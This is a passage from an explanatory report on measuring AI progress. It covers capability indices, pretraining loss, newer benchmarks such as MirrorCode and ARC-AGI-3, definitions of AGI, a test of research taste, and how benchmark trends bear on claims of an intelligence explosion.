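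The best evidence that distances on the index are meaningful is that they agree with quantities not used to build it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If the scale were badly distorted, both relationships should be curved.

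This reply has limits, because models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, so a scale that preserved only the order might fit almost as well. Still, some differences are large enough that they would remain under any plausible distortion of the scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, while GPT-4o is only 0.17 units above it, so the first gap is about six times the second. By comparison, a doubling in the rate of progress is a modest bend in a line, which a different curve or mix of tests could produce or remove. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore needs support from measures with units of their own, such as hours of work saved or what customers will pay.

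### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers can then measure, without any test questions, how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. If that was 25%, the word's loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The average over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

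Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use this number to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, began by publishing the company's own figures. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of text from its own code, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, which means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

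One advantage of this measure is that no model will reach a perfect score, because nobody can predict every token. The loss must still level off at some unknown point, where only real unpredictability remains. A long text also contains far more tokens than a benchmark has questions, so the measurement is less noisy. And a lower loss may give developers a sign of new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them.

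But the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on training. The table shows the figures from his article, as 机器之心 reports them.

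| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, but that can't explain a reversal between two OpenAI models. Pretraining loss can therefore fail even to rank models correctly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound.

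The same gap shows up over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training. Since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than before, but their ECI has not risen correspondingly faster, so there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

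Loss is even less reliable for comparing models from different companies, because each company uses its own text and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is three times better at anything. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 30, the one that divides it into 20 tokens has a loss of 1.5 per token and the one that divides it into 30 has a loss of 1.0. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a common text. They would still have to agree on a text that none of them has trained on, and a company that trains mostly on code would do better if the text were code.

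Loss has exact units, but nobody knows how to translate them into abilities. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Someone will still have to give such a model tasks to find out what it can do.

### Harder tests and what they cost

Classic reasoning tests have text-only questions and easily graded answers, and human experts can solve them within hours and do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers this combination obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features. The easiest to give up is the text-only format. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. In May 2026 the top models got about 40% right. One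 person can still make a useful test of this kind in a week.

Benchmarks can also use **long coding tasks** instead of short ones. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run on any input to see the output. Test makers can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program, from utilities of ten or a hundred lines up to systems with tens of millions.

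Even so, models became able to solve many of the tasks before the benchmark was released, including rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown, a simple formatting language, into web pages. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guessed on Epoch AI's podcast that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but he had no measurements. The best models had not finished the hardest programs, of roughly 100,000 lines, with up to about a billion tokens per attempt, though he suspected that more tokens would be enough. MirrorCode's main weakness is that its tasks are unusually precise. A model can always compare its program with the original to see what is still wrong, whereas most programmers first have to work out what the customer wants. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles vaguely specified work.

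**Unsolved research problems** can test models beyond what people have already solved. FrontierMath: Open Problems contains mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but a program can check proposed solutions. Each contributor supplies a problem and writes the checking program, so many mathematicians can work in parallel. Finding suitable problems is the slow part, because few are unsolved, interesting and automatically checkable. As with FrontierMath Erdős, there are no answers to leak. But nobody knows how hard the problems are, so a score of two out of twenty could mean that two of them were easier than people thought. A solved problem also drops out of the test for later models, because its solution may end up in their training data.

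Optimisation tasks have a similar advantage, and they produce a graded result. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A model that beats the best human version can still raise its score, so the scale doesn't stop at human level. But gains may shrink as programs approach the fastest possible speed, and a smaller gain wouldn't then mean a weaker model.

**Work that experts judge** can be used to measure AI, though it is harder to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI suggests using other existing contests and reviews in the same way, for example to see whether an AI can win a best-paper award at a machine learning conference or publish a law review article. Existing judges already have established standards, which a test maker would otherwise need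 years to develop. But experts have to spend time on every answer, and they can disagree, as the maintainers in METR's study did when they rejected human fixes that their own projects had once accepted. Acceptance standards can also change from year to year, so a prize or a publication works better as a milestone than as a scale.

**Uplift trials** measure how much AI helps people, which tests of AI alone don't show. Experimenters randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the time taken or the quality of the work. The result has a natural unit, such as hours saved, and isn't capped at human ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

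Random assignment matters because people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Later METR work pointed to a real speed-up of up to about 20%, with many caveats. Some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and held them back from the study. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the study underestimated the speed-up, and this problem will grow as people rely on AI more.

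Uplift trials also take a lot of skilled work. Suppose the time needed for a task typically varies by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. An experimenter would need about 300 tasks with AI and 300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in speed at 95% confidence. At two hours per task, that is 1,200 hours. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces the number needed, but the models may still be out of date by the time the results appear.

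| Kind of test | Main cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Engineers, and up to about a billion tokens per attempt | Slow to build, automatic to grade | Covers only precisely specified work |
| Unsolved problems | Mathematicians who find problems and write checkers | Quick to grade once built | Unknown difficulty and few successes |
| Expert-judged work | Expert time for every answer | Slow to grade | Judges disagree and standards shift |
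| Uplift trials | Hundreds of hours of skilled work | Slow at every stage | People may refuse to work without AI |

### Why Epoch AI is less alarmed

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks people have overreacted to saturation. AI has become too capable for its tests at least twice before, around GPT-4 and again with the first reasoning models, and each time researchers found harder ones. A carefully made test can also stay useful through such a change. GPQA's makers, for example, paid several experts to review each question. By Burnham's account, the test dates from late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and became saturated only two years later.

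The cost of benchmarks is a weaker objection than it seems, because their results become more valuable as models become more capable. Burnham suggests comparing the budget for benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies. Time is a harder constraint, so Burnham would release a few difficult tasks early and drop the project if models solve them. Adamczewski adds that AI also helps to build benchmarks. He estimates that it makes him about twice as fast, though he is very unsure of the number.

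Burnham also sees value in a test that models saturate on the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. As long as someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get a model to do a useful task, that task can go into a new benchmark.

This is a good argument that researchers can keep finding out what current models can and cannot do, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to track progress over years. A test that lasts three months shows little about the pace of change unless earlier models take it too, and few people want to pay to run old models. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer run it on new tests to link them to older ones.

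## What an exhausted benchmark says about general intelligence

A capability index can show that one model is stronger than another, but no score on it marks the point where a model becomes an AGI. People who claim that a system is an AGI therefore usually argue from the tests it has exhausted, meaning those on which it scores near the maximum. The argument has four premises:

1. The tests are valid, so a top score means that the system has the abilities they are supposed to measure.
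2. The tasks cover the abilities that make up general intelligence.
3. Success carries over from the tests to work that nobody has tested.
4. The definition of AGI requires nothing more.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but in real cases at least one of them usually fails.

Chess covers too narrow a range of tasks to measure general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The match was a sound test of chess ability, but people had expected a win to show more than that, because a person needs memory, planning and concentration to play well and can use them elsewhere. Deep Blue won largely by searching around 200 million positions a second, which was no use for anything but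 chess.

MMLU has questions from 57 subjects, but it tests few abilities. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) later graded the same model on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 got 8 points for general knowledge and 4 for mathematics, but none for reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, vision or hearing.

Even a test designed to measure general intelligence can have this problem. In the first version of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only about 7 million parameters that scores about 45% on these puzzles but can do almost nothing else. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general-purpose model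 from October 2026, scored 22.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The narrower system scored much higher, though the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

A model can do well on one test and badly on a similar one. ARC-AGI-2 uses grid puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions, but both require the solver to work out unfamiliar rules. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Part of that gap may come from test settings, which matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody could have predicted the second score from the first.

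### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

If an AGI must pass every test that ordinary humans pass, a system that fails one of those tests is not an AGI. But no number of passes proves that a system is an AGI, because it may pass every existing test and still fail the next one.

Real tests involve some luck, so it's more accurate to put this in terms of probabilities. Say we think there is a 10% chance that a system is an AGI. An AGI would pass a certain new test 98% of the time, and other frontier models would pass it 20% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is an AGI rises to

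0.1 × 0.98 / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 35%.

If it fails, the probability drops to 0.3%. The pass makes AGI a serious possibility, while the failure nearly rules it out.

Now suppose the test is exhausted. An AGI still passes it 98% of the time, but other frontier models now pass 97% of the time. A pass leaves the probability at about 10%. A failure lowers it only to 7%, because a strong model that fails such an easy test has probably just made a stray error. An exhausted test therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim.

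Passing many tests can still be strong evidence if the tests are different enough. Passing five independent tests like the new one would raise the probability from 10% to 99.7%. But if any model that passes the first also passes the other four, passing all five gives no more evidence than passing one, and the probability rises only to 35%. Existing benchmarks are probably closer to the second case, since their makers mostly choose self-contained tasks that a program can grade.

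A failure refutes the claim only if ordinary people pass the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that humans can solve 100% of them, but a typical person may not solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which suggests that some players did not. A model that misses a few games may therefore do as well as the average player.

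The tester also has to give the model a fair chance. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and code. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced much of the low score to the harness. One setting keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condenses long histories. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Three times 7.8% is still only about 23%, so the low score was evidence against GPT-5.6 being an AGI, but weaker evidence than it had seemed.

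### What the definitions require

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 of 10 points for reasoning about new problems, and 4 for vision. It got zero for long-term memory storage, which means retaining what it learns from experience.

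The framework describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so testers can replace an exhausted test without changing the definition. It leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to predict which jobs AI will automate.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, rates this definition highly for breadth. Because an existing theory fixes the ten domains in advance, nobody can call a system general by picking the domains where it does well. But the definition doesn't require success under new conditions, the third premise of the argument from tests. It also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

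Other critics object to how the total score is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed, although it's doubtful that a system that retains nothing is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average, which lets strong domains make up for weak ones.

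If we take the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten domain scores instead, its overall score is 0%, because it scored zero for memory. If it earned a single point for memory, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%. Neither average is an obviously correct measure of how close GPT-5 is to AGI. But both give 100% only to a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether a system counts as having reached AGI.

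In 2023, a group at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed defining AGI by levels instead of a single threshold. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and higher levels require the 90th or 99th percentile. The group placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level, "emerging". To apply this scheme, a tester needs results from many skilled people and a test on which it is possible to score above the median. If most skilled adults get everything right, the test can't distinguish a competent AGI from a better one.

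François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI in 2019, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A test of this has to use tasks that are new to the system and record how much practice the system needed. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar puzzles, the test no longer measures learning, even if the model's score is only 50%.

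OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An October 2026 article in EconoTimes notes that OpenAI highlighted Astra's 99.9% on the games but reported no result on GDPval, its own test of professional work. Astra's 20.8% on the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to this definition than any puzzle score, and it counts against the claim.

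| Definition | What the system has to do | What one failed test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Not an AGI, if the task belongs to a domain and such adults can do it |
| Morris and colleagues ("competent" level) | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Little, because the definition allows exceptions |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not an AGI, if the system had the same chance to learn as people did |
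| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Little, unless the test represents a large share of paid work |

The strict asymmetry between failing and passing therefore holds only for definitions that require every ability. If a definition requires "most" tasks, a single failure proves little, and a tester needs a representative sample of tasks. But nobody has an agreed list of all cognitive tasks or all paid work to sample from.

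### ARC-AGI and the search for a test that AI fails

Each version of ARC-AGI was hard for AI when it was released, but ordinary people could solve it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Failing such a test can refute the claim that a system is an AGI. Once AI caught up, the foundation made a new version.

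| Version | Tasks | Early AI result | Best result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | Below 20% until 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grid puzzles that combine several rules | 24.0%, the winning entry in the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% in March 2026 | 100%, with a harness suited to the model |

The first version lasted longest. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% for five years. A competition with a $600,000 prize for passing 85% then attracted more than 1,430 teams, and the winner that year reached 55.5%. Scores on the third version rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in late July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had almost completed it by early September.

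Cheaper systems soon followed. Entries in the foundation's competitions must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model and scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

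Frieder's system for the games tests guesses about the rules by trying short sequences of actions, and it records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The model was not trained on the test games, but a person who knew what kind of games to expect designed this procedure. Frieder attributes the result to many such design choices rather than to any single component. Some of the system's ability to handle new situations therefore came from the designer. The definition of AGI requires a system to handle new situations by itself, and the score doesn't separate the designer's contribution from the model's.

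ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency, and Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer, when run at its maximum reasoning setting with the harness that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Astra did cost more than people, however. A run of the test at that setting cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed.

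Counting actions in the game also leaves out everything the player learned beforehand. People have a lifetime of experience with objects and games, and Astra's training may have included many games and puzzles. Chollet's definition requires the tester to account for this prior learning, but nobody has a common unit for measuring a person's experience and a model's training. Astra's result therefore shows that it can learn these games in fewer moves than people, but not that it learns as efficiently as they do in general.

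ARC-AGI-3 could still refute the claim under ARC Prize's stricter standard harness, in which a model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon has 49.8%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which the standard harness prevents models from doing, so a failure under it is fairly weak evidence against AGI. The harness is better suited to comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

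ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It may be an excellent test of AI, but failing it might not refute a claim of AGI the way failing the earlier versions did. If most people can't come up with the new ideas either, a model that fails the test may still match ordinary humans.

### Arguments that AGI has arrived, and that it hasn't

The best-known claim that AGI has arrived came with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Zeeb, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*). His claim is based on the model's overall capability, and the main public evidence for that is its record benchmark scores. It doesn't address OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI, which would require evidence about most paid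 work.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a human-like mind or every skill, since no person has every skill. We credit other people with general intelligence without testing them on everything, because it best explains what we see them do. Chen and his co-authors think the same reasoning applies to language models.

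This is a serious answer to the problem of transfer, because it would make the missing tests unnecessary. Its weak point is the comparison with people. Human abilities tend to go together, the finding behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so someone who can prove theorems can almost certainly also remember the next day what they have learned. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics but zero for storing memories. We can therefore infer less about a model's other abilities from a strong result in one area than we could about a person's.

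Chen's side can reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be generally intelligent, so a missing ability doesn't rule out general intelligence. That seems right for the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". But an employer would want to know about the amnesia before assigning a month-long project. Much of this disagreement is about what "intelligent" should mean, and more test results wouldn't settle that.

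Newer evidence has strengthened the case for transfer in mathematics. The ARC Prize team cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof about a version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The team thinks these results draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. No test contained the answers to these problems, and the proofs are much better evidence of ability outside tests than another full score would be. However, models can check their own work more easily in mathematics than in any other field.

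The foundation still does not consider a full score on its test to be proof of AGI, and it said so before any model came close to one. It argues that the test covers too little, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Hendrycks and colleagues instead point to specific abilities that the models they tested lacked, above all memory. Their scores are from October 2025 and can't show whether a late 2026 model has the same gaps, so anyone who applies this argument to Astra has to test Astra for them.

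Others argue that models are still poor at work that is hard to check, as METR's judgment tasks suggest. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people who say this confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks, though he thinks a few abilities, including research taste, may be improving more slowly than average. His objection applies to people who expect the gap to last. Even if he is right and models will probably match people at this work in 2028, they don't yet match them in 2026.

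### A test of research judgment

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models have one ability of this kind, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A good choice at this stage can save months of work, but nobody can check it by running a program.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals to answer research questions, most of which Claude had derived from 93 proposals by people. Four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. Among preferences they still held with strong confidence afterwards, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only these preferences, and only if the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals,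 with an estimated agreement of 77%. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of those pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

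The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, since it is about 2.5 standard errors wide if the errors in the two figures are independent. It is less clear that Fable 5 did better than chance on the full test. On 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 5.2 points, and the best of ten guessing models would score about 58% on average. If Fable 5's score was partly luck, that may be why the newer models failed to improve on it.

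But Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, well above chance. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. Such a model may recognise good research in general and still pick the wrong proposal when both are on topic.

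The answer key also consists of researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagrees with the key could be right. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since other researchers agreed with the key far more often than the models did. But researchers with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a model that avoided those mistakes would lose points.

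A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and adds that Fable 5 used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. The answer key would be less reliable if the researchers rushed, and 60% would underestimate Fable 5's ability if more tokens or web access would have raised its score. As with GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, the way to find out is to rerun the test with more generous settings.

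Results are very different when the test measures taste by outcomes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open research problems from AI development. The model planned experiments, a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. The study compared how much computing the model and human experts needed to reach the same result. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

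The two tests don't contradict each other. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and the model soon learns whether an experiment worked, while in TASTE the model has to choose a direction without such feedback. People call both abilities "research taste", and current models seem to have much more of the first. The evidence is thin, though, because one test has eight tasks and the other has 92 pairs.

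Even if the gap on TASTE is real, it's only weak evidence that the models are not AGIs. Most well-educated adults have never studied AI safety and might do no better than chance, so Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't require this skill. Judging research proposals is a tiny part of all economically valuable work, so failing at it hardly matters under OpenAI's definition. ARC Prize's definition does include this skill, because people can learn it. But that definition is about learning, and the models had no chance to learn from the researchers' judgments. A better test would show a model a few hundred of the researchers' earlier judgments, with reasons, and compare how quickly it learns their standards with how quickly a new colleague does.

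## What benchmark trends say about an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by a feedback loop in which AI contributes to AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI contributes more. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and people now often call it recursive self-improvement. The idea concerns how fast AI improves and why, whereas whether a model is an AGI depends on what it can do.

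An AGI could exist without starting such a loop. If running it cost as much as a researcher's salary, companies could afford only a limited number of copies, and research would continue at roughly its old pace. A system could also start the loop without being an AGI, if it were very good at improving its successor's training but useless at most other work. So no level of ability on a benchmark can show that an explosion has begun.

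### The condition for progress that speeds itself up

Models of the loop often track software efficiency, the amount of work an AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI research. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If AI does all the research and the amount of computing power stays the same, twice as much labour is available for each doubling as for the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

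| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, 8 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 1 year each |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 1 year, 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months |

Progress can therefore speed itself up without more computing power only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. Nobody in the field seems to take that literally, because some limit would stop the process first.

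The condition ignores how long one round of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to build a new model before that model can do research. If this takes at least three months, the loop runs at most four times a year. Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each round can bring a larger improvement than the last. But it can't rise towards infinity by a fixed date unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero.

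The condition also counts only the amount of AI labour, not its quality. Higher efficiency lets a company run more copies of the same AI researcher, but a thousand copies may never have the idea that one better researcher would have. The same paper treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter. A model of rising intelligence would need a unit of intelligence, and there is no agreed unit.

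### Steady progress can look like acceleration

We can't estimate r from benchmark scores, because they don't record how much research went into a model. Often we can't even tell from them whether progress has sped up. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year, from −3 to 3, and that the score on a test is 1/(1 + exp(−ability)).

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
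| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The pace of AI progress does not change between year 3 and year 6. Yet in year 3, an observer would see that the yearly gain in benchmark score had tripled in two years and might conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun. In year 6, the same observer might conclude that progress had stalled.

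A benchmark's ceiling can also hide a real acceleration in ability. If ability starts at 1 and rises by 1, 1.5, and then 2 units in successive years, the score rises by 15, 9, and then 2.5 points.

If the curve is known, we can convert scores back to abilities with ln(score/(1 − score)), but FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that this may not help much. The best score rose from 6.3% in July 2025 to 38% in early 2026 and 97.6% in September, with each rise taking six to eight months. On the ability scale, the first rise is 2.2 units. The second looks like an acceleration, but it could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.0 units because Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from 87% to 99.6%.

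But the first two scores come from before Epoch AI's corrections, when the ceiling may have been as low as 62%. If it was, the models had solved about 10% and 61% of the sound problems, which makes the first rise 2.6 units and the second between 1.4 and 5.1. The speed of progress on this kind of mathematics may therefore have roughly halved or roughly doubled, and chance in the earlier scores adds further uncertainty.

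Measures that combine many tasks are more useful. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The arrival of reasoning models seems to have caused this acceleration. A new training method like the one behind these models can speed up progress once, even if people invented it without help from AI. In an intelligence explosion, progress has to keep getting faster because AI does more of the research. Both cases can produce the same trend for the first year or two, and only evidence from inside AI companies can distinguish them.

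### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff collected such evidence at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

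METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks in its opening, which says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

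The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It notes, too, that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models' scores, which the estimate of a speed-up depends on, are the least certain.

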